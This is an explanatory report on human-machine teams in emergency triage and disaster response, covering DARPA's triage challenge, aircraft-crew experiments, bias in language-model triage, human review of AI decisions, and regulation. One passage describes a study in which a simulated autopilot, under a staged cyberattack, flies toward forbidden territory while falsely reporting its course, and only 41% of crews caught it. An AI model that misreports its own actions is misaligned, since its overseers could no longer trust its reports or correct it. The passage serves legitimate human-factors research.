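A partner could also begin with the least disruptive signal and use a more disruptive one only if nobody responds. When a dose is due, the cart could blink its lights until someone confirms that the patient has had the drug. If nobody confirms this within 20 seconds, the loudspeaker could play a short reminder at the next gap in conversation. The right delay would depend on the drug. A hospital could test the scheme in drills by counting late doses and asking staff about their workload.

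## What happens when the partner misjudges the situation

The harm a partner's mistake does depends partly on whether anyone's ordinary work would expose it. A nurse who hears the wrong drawer number finds out within seconds, when she opens the drawer and the epinephrine isn't there. Medics may never find out that a casualty icon is the wrong colour, because they use the colour to decide which casualties to look at.

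### How a mistake reaches the patient

Suppose a drone photographs the market in DARPA's tornado scenario and misses a man under a collapsed awning. No icon for him appears on the medics' phones, so the place where he lies looks the same on the map as one the drone searched properly and found empty. A medic may still hear him shouting, but a team that treats the map as complete has less reason to stop and listen.

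If the software detects a casualty but misjudges the person's condition, the medics at least know where the person is. It might classify a woman who is losing consciousness as stable because she is sitting quietly. Anyone who spoke to her would notice, but hurried medics walk past casualties marked green to reach those marked red.

A forecast can be wrong even when the partner has read every sign correctly. A man with a normal pulse may be bleeding internally, and software that predicts he will stay stable for an hour will give his place in the ambulance to someone else. A medic who checks his pulse will find it consistent with the prediction, and the ambulance may have left by the time his pulse changes.

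An automated partner can give the right answer too late. The sepsis score in the study by Zhang and colleagues depended on test results that weren't available when a patient arrived. An accuracy test would count a late warning as correct, even though the patient had gone untreated in the meantime.

People have the least time to intervene when the partner takes a wrong action itself. If it only recommends the wrong casualty for evacuation, a medic can still object while the crew loads the stretcher, but if it sends the ambulance, someone has to notice, call the driver and find another vehicle. The partner can also misread its teammates and, for example, take over a task from a nurse who was coping.

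*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples to show that automation can perform as designed and still endanger people who don't understand what it is doing. A drone that leaves to recharge, as its designers intended, creates the same gap in the search as a broken one if the medics think it is still searching. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that sorting failures into types could help testers identify hazards. For example, they could remove one casualty from the map, delay another's assessment by five minutes, and record who notices.

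### When the aircraft pilot failed

Cooke's laboratory ran such tests with its simulated aircraft crews. In one experiment, reported by McNeese and colleagues, 22 pairs of students worked as navigator and photographer with a pilot they believed was software. A trained experimenter played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions on two days, one or two weeks apart, and had limited time to deal with each failure.

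In an automation failure, a display lost information such as the distance to the target, and the crew had to get it from someone else's screen. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or moved on before the photographer had a good picture, and the others had to keep sending it the correct information. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it. The crew could overcome this only by noticing the route and alerting an intelligence officer.

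Crews overcame 65% of automation failures and 64% of autonomy failures, but only nine of 22 crews (41%) overcame the cyberattack, in which the aircraft's messages contradicted its movements. The other crews failed to stop the aircraft, even though the researchers had pointed out the forbidden location to navigators during training and told them whom to alert.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that false reports are harder to handle than other failures. Each crew faced the attack only once, late in a long day, and that mission had 20 targets, compared with 11 to 13 in earlier ones. With 22 crews, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 64%.

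Although crews overcame the other two kinds of failure at similar rates, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that they overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures as the missions went on. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues found that crews made better progress towards their targets when displays failed than when the pilot did. They suggest that a blank display is obvious to the person using it, while odd behaviour by the pilot takes longer to recognise. Crews may also have trusted the pilot more than themselves and let the failure continue.

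The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they call for different remedies. If people don't notice the fault, the partner needs a clearer display of what it is doing. If they notice the fault but defer to the partner, they need permission and practice to challenge it.

Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two days. The paper describes the scale in opposite directions in two places, but McNeese and colleagues interpret the change as a loss of trust. Crews that performed poorly also trusted the pilot less on some questions. Low trust may have made them perform worse, or they may have lost trust because things kept going wrong.

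### What recovering crews did

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* compares two crews in the final mission. In the better crew, all three members sent more messages during every failure, and the crew overcame all of them, including the cyberattack. The weaker crew also sent more messages when a display failed, and solved that problem. But its navigator took no part when the pilot malfunctioned, and its photographer may not have noticed the attack. The researchers chose these crews to illustrate high and low performance, so the comparison can only suggest what helps.

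*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* reports more broadly that high-performing crews matched their communication to the complexity of the failure better than other crews did. Requests for information seemed particularly important. In routine work, frequent requests usually mean that team members aren't anticipating each other's needs. During a failure, however, a question such as "what altitude are you set to?" can reveal that the pilot misunderstood an earlier message.

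Asking the partner questions is much less useful if its answers are also wrong. During the cyberattack, the pilot reported that the aircraft was going to the right place, and the crew needed to compare those reports with the aircraft's actual course. Similarly, a rescue team could check a drone's report that it has searched a basement against a separate record of where it flew.

Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, wanted a measure of how well a crew recovers. They compared its efficiency at the target where something failed with its efficiency at the next one:

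recovery score = score at next target − score at failure target

A crew that scores 500 during the failure and 900 afterwards gets a recovery score of 400. A crew that handles the failure well and scores 900 both times gets 0, and so does one that scores 400 both times. The recovery score therefore makes sense only alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

Across two experiments, how quickly crews reorganised their messages, controls and aircraft after a failure was consistently related to this score and to efficiency at the targets. It was less consistently related to whether they overcame the failure, possibly because a crew can respond quickly but choose the wrong response.

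### Training for failure

Training should help if people struggle with a failing partner partly because they have never practised with one. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, using 30 crews, ten for each kind. An experimenter again played the software pilot. All crews received half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then flew five missions, the last four of which contained failures.

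Coordination training was meant to get people to share information sooner. During practice, the pilot sent or requested target information after 20 seconds, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups. People also saw slides encouraging them to pass on what their teammates needed. Calibration training prepared people for a fallible partner. They read in the slides that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again. The third group received only the basic training.

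In a study by Johnson and colleagues, crews with coordination training overcame the pilot's failures more often than crews with basic training (p = 0.024), but calibration training did not improve performance on these failures. The coordination, calibration and basic training groups did not differ significantly on equipment failures (p = 0.853). The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures.

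The researchers think this happened because the coordination training taught one routine. People learned to send the usual information to the usual person more quickly, which also helps when the pilot keeps misunderstanding messages. They didn't learn to find a new route for a message when the photographer could no longer write to the pilot. For a rescue team, training for that would mean drills in which the medics' phones stop receiving updates and someone has to relay casualties' locations by radio.

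Johnson and colleagues divided the number of times people offered information, suggestions or plans by the number of times they asked for something. Crews with coordination training had a higher ratio than both other groups. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2020), in *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions*, add that these crews offered more information but asked for about as much as the others. They also found that the difference seemed to shrink over time, so crews may need more than one practice session.

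These crews also photographed targets more efficiently than crews with basic training (p = 0.007), but not significantly more efficiently than crews with calibration training. The analysis appears to count each target as a separate result, even though just ten crews produced all the results in each group. This can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

After the last mission, crews that had received calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups did, but a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. Johnson and colleagues interpret the stable trust as a sign that people had realistic expectations. Crews could also have kept trusting the pilot because they hadn't noticed how serious its faults were.

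People in the experiment also had little chance to act on better-calibrated trust, because only the pilot could steer the aircraft. A crew that doubted the pilot could only keep sending messages or give up, whereas a medic who doubts a green icon can go and look at the casualty. Warnings about a partner's limits might therefore help more in a disaster than they did in the experiment, especially if they specify which cases to check.

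### When language models triage patients

Emergency departments also make triage mistakes without AI. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which staff miscategorized about 33% of the most urgent patients. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a priority. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* cites a study using a Korean triage scale in which nurses had an error rate of 14.7%. These rates come from different patients and scales, but they show that a triage tool could improve on current practice without being perfect.

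One tool seems to have helped in practice. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which, after a department introduced AI support, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care and patients moved through the department faster.

Accuracy on written cases is harder to interpret. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models chose the right level of care 89% of the time across 50 written cases. Half of those cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models generally recognised the emergencies and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. These mistakes do less harm than missing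 an emergency, but they could be more common in practice, because minor problems make up a much larger share of real cases than they did in this test.

Incomplete information is another difficulty. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or patients differed from those in the training data. That is encouraging for emergencies, where staff may know little about a patient. They also examined bias by sex and race, which they describe as pervasive in the title.

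Extra information can mislead a model too. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, a paper in the journal npj Digital Medicine. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts to pair patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival. One patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source language models had to choose which patient should come first. With only neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time.

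The researchers then added details such as psychiatric history, drug use and earlier visits. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the models' choice away from the patient who later deteriorated. This label did harm with every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in the same way in up to 9.5% of comparisons.

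The researchers also compared neutral wording ("established patient with multiple chronic conditions") with stigmatising wording ("17 visits in the past 12 months"). Stigmatising versions caused more harmful changes in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful changes. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' findings, since they used other models and methods, and Jarrett stresses that bias varies by model.

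These percentages do not estimate how often real triage would go wrong. As Alexander describes the test, the researchers added the detail to the patient who later deteriorated, so a bias against patients with that detail could only lower a model's accuracy. If they had added it to the other patient, the same bias would have raised accuracy. Average accuracy could therefore look acceptable even if a model kept ranking patients with a psychiatric history too low. The models also compared only two patients at a time, and no hospital used their answers to treat anyone.

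Stigmatising details can be clinically important, so removing them from the record is not a simple solution. Whether someone injected heroin this morning can matter a great deal if he is now struggling to breathe. Jarrett and colleagues recommend that, before a triage model influences care, hospitals check it against the outcomes of their own past patients and test whether stigmatising details change its recommendations. A hospital could run both tests without risk to patients.

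### How many errors a busy medic can catch

Designers often answer concerns about wrong triage by having a person review the machine's decisions. How much this helps depends on how many decisions the person can review and which ones.

Suppose a partner triages all 54 casualties in the tornado scenario and gets 10% of them wrong. That is 5.4 errors on average. A medic has time to review 18 casualties, a third of the total, and catches 80% of the errors among them. The expected number of errors she catches is

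total errors × share in the reviewed group × share she catches

If she picks the 18 at random, they contain a third of the errors, and she catches 5.4 × 1/3 × 0.8, or about 1.4. If the partner lists its least certain judgements first, and the first 18 contain 70% of the errors, she catches 5.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 3.0. This reduces the number of errors left from 4.0 to 2.4 without extra work for her.

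| How the medic reviews 18 of 54 casualties | Errors in that group | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, catches 80% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Least certain first, catches 80% | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Least certain first, catches 40% | 3.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

In the last row, she catches only 40%, as may happen if she is tired, or if she sees the machine's category before she looks at the casualty and accepts it too readily. A well-chosen list then does hardly better than a random one with a careful reviewer.

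Review can also introduce errors. If the medic wrongly changes 5% of the correct judgements she reviews, she adds about 0.8 errors in the random group, which has 16.2 correct judgements. This lowers the net reduction in errors from 1.4 to 0.6. If she reviews the least certain casualties first, she adds about 0.7 errors, and the net reduction is still 2.3.

All of these figures are invented, but some of the limits of review don't depend on the exact numbers. Even a perfect reviewer of the 18 least certain casualties would leave an average of 1.6 errors among the casualties the partner was confident about. Reviewing the icons also can't reveal casualties the drone missed. If there are 60 casualties and the drone has found 54, somebody has to search the ground for the other six.

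Several errors can share one cause, although this calculation might suggest that they arise independently. For example, dust on a drone's lens could affect its assessment of every casualty in one street. A medic who finds two mistakes there should therefore stop working down the list and check the rest of the street.

### Showing uncertainty and withholding an answer

A partner can produce a useful review list only if it can roughly estimate its own uncertainty. Its confidence is calibrated if it is correct in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. In this example, a partner that reported 90% for all 54 casualties would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the medic decide whom to check. A team can test in drills whether the partner's confidence is useful by counting how many errors fall in the third of cases with the lowest confidence.

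The partner also has to show its uncertainty briefly, since disclosing it indiscriminately can add workload, as *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns. A dashed outline around the icons that need checking again would probably be enough.

A partner can also abstain from giving a category when it is too unsure. This avoids anchoring the medic on a doubtful answer but gives her more work. If the partner abstains on ten casualties and she needs two minutes for each, she spends 20 minutes on assessments that it would otherwise have attempted.

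The partner is most likely to abstain when conditions are bad, which is also when medics have the least time to take over. In heavy smoke, it might abstain on every casualty at once. The team needs a plan for that case, such as going back to paper triage tags. The icon should be labelled "not assessed", since a medic could think a grey or missing icon means the casualty is well.

### Choosing which mistakes to risk

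Designers can also make the partner favor the less harmful error. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold as the rule for adapting to a medic's workload. If a missed emergency is R times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer a patient whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1 / (1 + R). This threshold is 10% when R is 9 and 1% when R is 99.

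In the same paper, the researchers show how to find the ratio a model acts on without access to its internal workings. They ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then find the ratio that best explains its choices across many patients. If a model estimates a 30% chance that a patient needs emergency care but recommends staying at home, it is acting as if a missed emergency were less than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Few doctors would accept that ratio, and a hospital could discover it before buying the software.

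A low threshold suits telephone advice better than triage at a mass-casualty site. An unnecessary trip to hospital usually takes some of one patient's time and money, whereas an unnecessary red icon can divert an ambulance from someone who is dying. If most of the 54 casualties have at least a 10% chance of being in danger, a cautious partner will mark most of them red, and the medics will no longer know where to start. The partner should instead rank casualties against each other there, and use the low threshold mainly to decide whom to check again.

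### Undoing mistakes and taking over

If the partner's mistake is reversible, people have time to notice and correct it. The partner could reserve a place in an ambulance for a casualty as soon as it has assessed him, but the ambulance would leave only after a medic had confirmed the choice. The partner could send a drone to search another street without confirmation, because the drone can turn back.

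Giving people a veto can provide both speed and safety only if they are watching. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people worked with simulated drones that had different levels of autonomy. The two highest levels were associated with less stress, lower workload and better performance overall. But when people could only veto what the drones did, they had trouble detecting the drones' mistakes. For an irreversible decision, requiring a medic's agreement is therefore safer than waiting 20 seconds for an objection, provided she has time to look at the casualty first.

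Repeated triage can correct early mistakes and update assessments that were right at the time but no longer are. If a partner misses a dangerous condition 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it will miss the same condition twice in only 1% of cases. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a camera that couldn't see a wound under a coat the first time probably won't see it the second time. A second look from a different angle, with a different sensor or by a person would help more.

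Repeating measurements also takes time. At 15 seconds per casualty for heart and breathing rates, one robot needs 13.5 minutes to measure all 54, not counting travel. A casualty who gets worse just after the robot leaves could wait at least that long for it to return. The partner might therefore revisit uncertain and borderline casualties more often than those medics have already examined.

When the partner fails altogether, someone has to take over. If the only message is "system error", the medics can't tell whether their map is entirely right or badly wrong. They need to know when the fault began, which area it affects and which judgements a person has confirmed. They also need to have agreed beforehand who will reassess the affected casualties.

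Mistakes can also pass from one person to the next at a handover, especially if software writes the summary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries written by GPT-4, now an old model, 42% included invented information and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Omissions were most common in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most errors had little potential for harm, averaging 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three scored 4 or more, which meant potential for permanent harm. Newer models may do better, but the next doctor still can't tell from a fluent summary what is missing.

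Labeling each fact as measured, inferred by software or confirmed by a person would help. Without these labels, one error can look like two independent findings. For example, if the software wrongly classifies a casualty as stable and a paramedic repeats this at the hospital door, the doctor may believe the paramedic has checked.

### What EU and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats several of these uses as high-risk. Its list covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities among them, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. A cart that only gives drawer numbers doesn't fit the list. The Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military purposes, so an army's battlefield triage system could be exempt even if a civilian version would be covered.

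The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to override the output or stop the system, and the Act mentions their tendency to rely on the system too much. It doesn't set a minimum time for review, so a supplier could give a medic an override button that she has no time to use. It would be hard to argue that this is effective oversight, though.

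Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for dispatch and triage systems, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Emergency services buying such systems should confirm which dates apply to their supplier, and can write the same requirements into the contract in either case.

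In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from that category. To qualify, the software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. It also must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors such as heart monitors. A robot that measures a casualty's pulse and assigns a triage category would fail the last condition regardless of how much time the medic had.

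Under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, time-critical use is a reason to regulate software as a device even if it passes the other tests for exemption, because a clinician may not have time to review how it reached its recommendation. A company therefore can't avoid the FDA's requirements for an emergency adviser merely by having the software display its reasons. The guidance isn't binding, though, and regulating a product as a device doesn't ban it.

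## Whether the teams perform better in tests and in real emergencies

A machine can meet all of these legal requirements without improving the team's performance. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the team with the people alone, the machine alone, or whichever of those two does better.

### Better than whom?

Suppose a medic working alone puts 70 of 100 casualties in the right triage category, the software alone gets 80 right, and the medic using the software gets 76. The medic does better with the software than without it, but worse than the software alone, because the medic overrules its correct categories more often than its wrong ones. If the software alone had got only 60 right and the pair still got 76, the pair would have done better than either alone.

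A hospital that wants to know whether a tool would help its staff should compare the team of staff and tool with the staff alone. If it is considering delegating the decision to the tool, it should also compare the team with the tool alone. Comparing the team with whichever performs better alone shows whether people and machine catch each other's mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Most of the experiments did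 not involve emergencies, and the AI in them is now several years old. With stronger models, teams could do worse than the AI alone more often, because the AI will more often be better at the task than the people.

Later experiments in medicine have had mixed results. Mastrianni and colleagues found that trauma clinicians got about two-thirds of their decisions right with AI recommendations and 55% without AI, but the recommendations were right 75% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues found that critical care physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the AI would have done alone, but not significantly better than physicians without AI.

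The trauma figures leave a lot of room for improvement. If clinicians are wrong in 45% of decisions, the AI is wrong in 25%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only about 11% (0.45 × 0.25). A team that always followed whichever one was right would make the right decision about 89% of the time.

Comparing a team with the machine alone makes no sense for work the machine can't do. A drone can't apply a tourniquet, so a team of medics and drones will always treat more people than drones alone. The comparison is still useful when the task is finding or sorting casualties.

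### How DARPA scored its final

As Violante points out, researchers cannot study real disasters like laboratory experiments, so DARPA staged simulated ones. *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos ganan 1,5 millones* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that the final ran from 5 to 13 November at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. About 500 volunteers took part, with make-up and artificial blood to simulate injuries.

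The machines first went through four component tests, which DARPA calls gates. They had 15 minutes to find casualties, and lost points for reporting someone who wasn't there. They then had five minutes to identify the severely injured. DARPA supplied everyone's position for this test so that a poor search wouldn't affect the result. Another test covered types of injury, alertness and evacuation priority, and an optional one covered heart and breathing rates.

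Testing each ability separately shows which one is weak, but it can make a system look better than it would be in use. If machines find 90% of casualties, correctly triage 90% of those, and choose the right evacuation priority for 90% of the ones they triaged correctly, only 73% of casualties, or about 39 out of 54, get through all three steps without an error.

Teams that passed advanced to the lane with medics, which uses the five-part score. The table shows one total calculated from invented results, assuming each part is scored from 0 to 100.

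| Part of the score | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties treated in time | 20% | 75 | 15 |
| Machines' speed and accuracy in locating casualties | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Machines' speed and accuracy in first triage | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Evacuation priorities | 15% | 70 | 10.5 |
| Choice of casualties for the first vehicles | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Total | | | 68 |

If the machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario, the bonus raises the total to 83.

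A rival team would earn 73 points if it had the same results except that its medics treated every severely injured casualty in time. If its operators steered the robots for half of the run, it would get no bonus and lose by ten points. With 16 severely injured casualties, the losing team would have treated four more of them in time than the winner. The highest score therefore doesn't necessarily go to the team that would save the most lives, though DARPA has good reason to reward autonomy, since steering robots takes up people who could be doing something else.

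Medics working without machines could earn at most 50 points, because the other half of the score depends on the machines. A fair comparison needs a measure that both groups can score on, such as the share of severely injured casualties treated in time.

### RoboScout and the medics who worked without machines

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the final and $1.5 million. It had come third in 2024 and second in 2025. In 2025 it also won an award for finding the most casualties, according to the university's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*.

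The team combines drones with three four-legged robots. Each robot has an arm with a camera that detects tiny changes in skin colour as blood flows, which software uses to estimate the pulse. A second camera measures chest movement to get the breathing rate. Fabbretti reports that the team's readings of these vital signs were the most accurate in the final. In WTOP's *U.Md.’s robot dog ‘Spot’ may soon be first on scene* (2025), the team's Derek Paley says the medic gets the results on a phone strapped to the chest. A robot that rates a casualty as critical can also shout "Medic, medic!"

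According to Fabbretti, rescuers with the machines found all of the simulated victims during the tests, while medics without machines found about half. The contest score can't be used to make this comparison with people alone. At those rates, rescuers with the machines would find about 27 more people in a scenario with 54 casualties.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large if both groups worked under similar conditions. But Fabbretti, whose article draws on the news site Infobae, does not report how many medics took part, how long they had or how many runs they did. The group without machines may also have had fewer people, because a robot team includes a crew at the launch area. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of people and have the extra members of the group without machines search on foot.

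"Found" could also mean different things for the two groups. A drone may find someone by photographing them from 50 metres up, whereas a medic without a drone usually has to walk to them. If the medics took 20 minutes to reach the people on the map, the gap between the groups would be smaller for treatment than for finding. And if the figures describe only the winning team, they probably overstate the technology's benefit, since winning a contest usually takes luck as well as skill.

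The machines plausibly helped medics find people, and may have helped a lot, but the reported figures don't establish how much or whether more casualties would have survived.

Fabbretti also writes that the robots needed human supervision for about 40% of their routes. This figure may not have been measured, because it is what remains after the 60% autonomy that DARPA required for the bonus.

### What the earlier rounds showed

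Results from earlier rounds varied greatly with the scenario. In 2025, when the teams faced darkness, smoke and partly buried casualties, a team called DART scored 536 points at a simulated plane crash, far ahead of everyone else. In a night ambush it scored 192 and came fourth, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*. UAS-DTU, a self-funded team, scored 109 points at the crash but 278 at night, one point behind the best. An emergency service that chose a system because it won at the plane crash could find that it performs much worse at night.

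Complete failures were common at first. In DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, 13 of the 33 runs in 2024 scored zero, compared with three of 18 in 2025. Some of the low-scoring teams did not return in 2025, which may explain part of the drop.

The 2025 scoring also encouraged guessing. A team got 4 points for correctly reporting whether a casualty had severe bleeding and lost 2 for a wrong answer. A machine that had no idea could toss a coin and expect to gain

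0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point

for each casualty. In a real emergency, a medic would be better off with an icon that says "not assessed". The final's test of injuries did not reward this kind of honesty either, because missing answers lowered the score just as wrong ones did.

DARPA also ran a competition in which software used records from real trauma centres to predict who would need life-saving treatment. The 2025 winner, MSAI, scored 25.87 when it had detailed health records and 25.53 when it had only vital signs. This is encouraging for disaster sites, where medics rarely have a casualty's records. But the competition tested the software alone, so it doesn't show how medics would have used the predictions.

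### Alerts during emergency calls

The clearest test in real emergencies is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether software could help dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller tells them. Recognition matters because the caller can then start chest compressions, which can keep the patient alive until the ambulance comes.

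The software analysed 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and handled the rest as usual without one.

Of the flagged calls, 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. These counts are consistent with a true effect from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the trial did not show that the alerts helped.

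Yet the software was better than the dispatchers at detecting cardiac arrests. Across all the calls, it detected 85% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts. The alerts could add little because the software mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Without alerts, dispatchers missed only 9.5% of the flagged arrests, so alerts could have raised recognition of those arrests by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

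Dispatchers had reason not to follow the alerts, because only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest. A dispatcher who treated every alert as an arrest would have to persuade about seven callers in eight to check the patient or start compressions that weren't needed. Dispatchers did not recognise 22 real arrests despite the alert.

Speech recognition has improved a lot since the trial. A newer model would still help dispatchers little if it improved mainly on easy calls, but it could help much more if it recognised cardiac arrests in confusing calls, such as those where the patient is still gasping. A new trial could check this by counting the arrests that the software recognises and dispatchers miss.

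### AI triage in emergency departments

The evaluation by Taylor and colleagues is more encouraging. Nurses got better at spotting patients who needed critical care while doing their usual work with real patients. The study also compares the human-autonomy team with people alone, which is the comparison a hospital needs before buying a system. Xi rates its evidence "2 (Good)", the second-highest rating on the website's scale.

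Better identification of critical patients is the more direct evidence for the tool. Patients also moved through the department faster, but extra staff, more free beds on the wards or a mild flu season could have caused that. The improvement can be attributed to the tool only if the evaluation could rule out such causes. Neither result shows that fewer patients died or suffered lasting harm.

Most other research on AI triage measures only the model's accuracy. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published between 2010 and 2025. They pooled the AUCs from four studies of adults in emergency departments. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.874. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, models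 with AI had AUCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative.

These scores are good, but they only measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. A nurse also needs to know when to act, so someone has to choose the level of risk at which the software raises an alarm. The AUC averages over every possible level, so one of two models with the same AUC may be better at the level a hospital uses. The reviewers also found that many studies did not properly report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match real ones. A model that ranked patients correctly might still give a 5% risk to people whose real risk was 15%.

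Ashour and El-Banna modelled 10,000 visits and estimated that AI-supported triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but wrongly raise the priority of 45 to 120 others. In a department with 200 visits a day, this would mean about one fewer missed patient every one to four days and about 1 to 2.5 extra false alarms a day.

Most hospitals would accept that exchange. But these figures come from assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the alarm is set, rather than from a count of patients. We also can't learn from the model whether nurses would respond to a true alarm after a week of false ones.

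The review's evidence on speed comes mainly from remote triage, in which a clinician assesses patients by video or telephone. Studies reported that patients waited 15% to 40% less for a clinical assessment, and that the share who left without seeing anyone fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. Much of this benefit may come from having a clinician available sooner, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of AI.

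### A wildfire assistant that pilots followed

NASA tested an assistant for people who supervise drones over wildfires. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten qualified drone pilots to manage four simulated drones at a time while they mapped a fire and the firebreaks that bulldozers had cut around it. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without.

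In every mission, either one drone's battery began to drain too fast or the weather changed and visibility fell for all four drones. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent chat messages when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as returning to base, and selected it on the screen so that the pilot only had to carry it out.

Workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly with and without the assistant, and the paper reports no significant difference in performance either. The number of pilots who responded to the problem looks very different:

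| Problem | Acted without the assistant | Acted with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Draining battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Poor visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For the battery, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, the probability of all eight differing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.008. The same calculation for the weather gives about 0.06. The response times don't reflect most of this effect because they exclude pilots who never responded. In bad weather, pilots took 34 seconds on average with the assistant and 67 without it, but the second figure covers only the five who responded.

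The assistant seems to have made pilots much more likely to deal with a failing battery, so "no significant gain" is too pessimistic a summary. However, the group was small, with ten people.

The questionnaires did not show this either. Pilots rated their situation awareness at 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, out of a possible 46. Seven of the ten said the display without the assistant gave them all the information they needed, although eight had done nothing about the battery. Pilots who never found out about the battery problem could not have reported overlooking it.

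The study doesn't show whether pilots working with the assistant do better than the machine would alone. The researchers scripted the assistant's messages, so its advice always fitted the problem. Nine pilots followed every recommendation, and the tenth acted before one arrived. A machine that carried out its own recommendations would have done about as well in these missions. To show that the pilots added something, the researchers would have to include wrong advice, such as a recommendation to land a drone where firefighters are working.

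### Disaster software with few measured results

Evidence from actual disasters is thin. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of people and AI in disaster management. It concludes that AI can improve awareness of the situation and speed up the response, but many of the results it cites measure how well a model classifies data.

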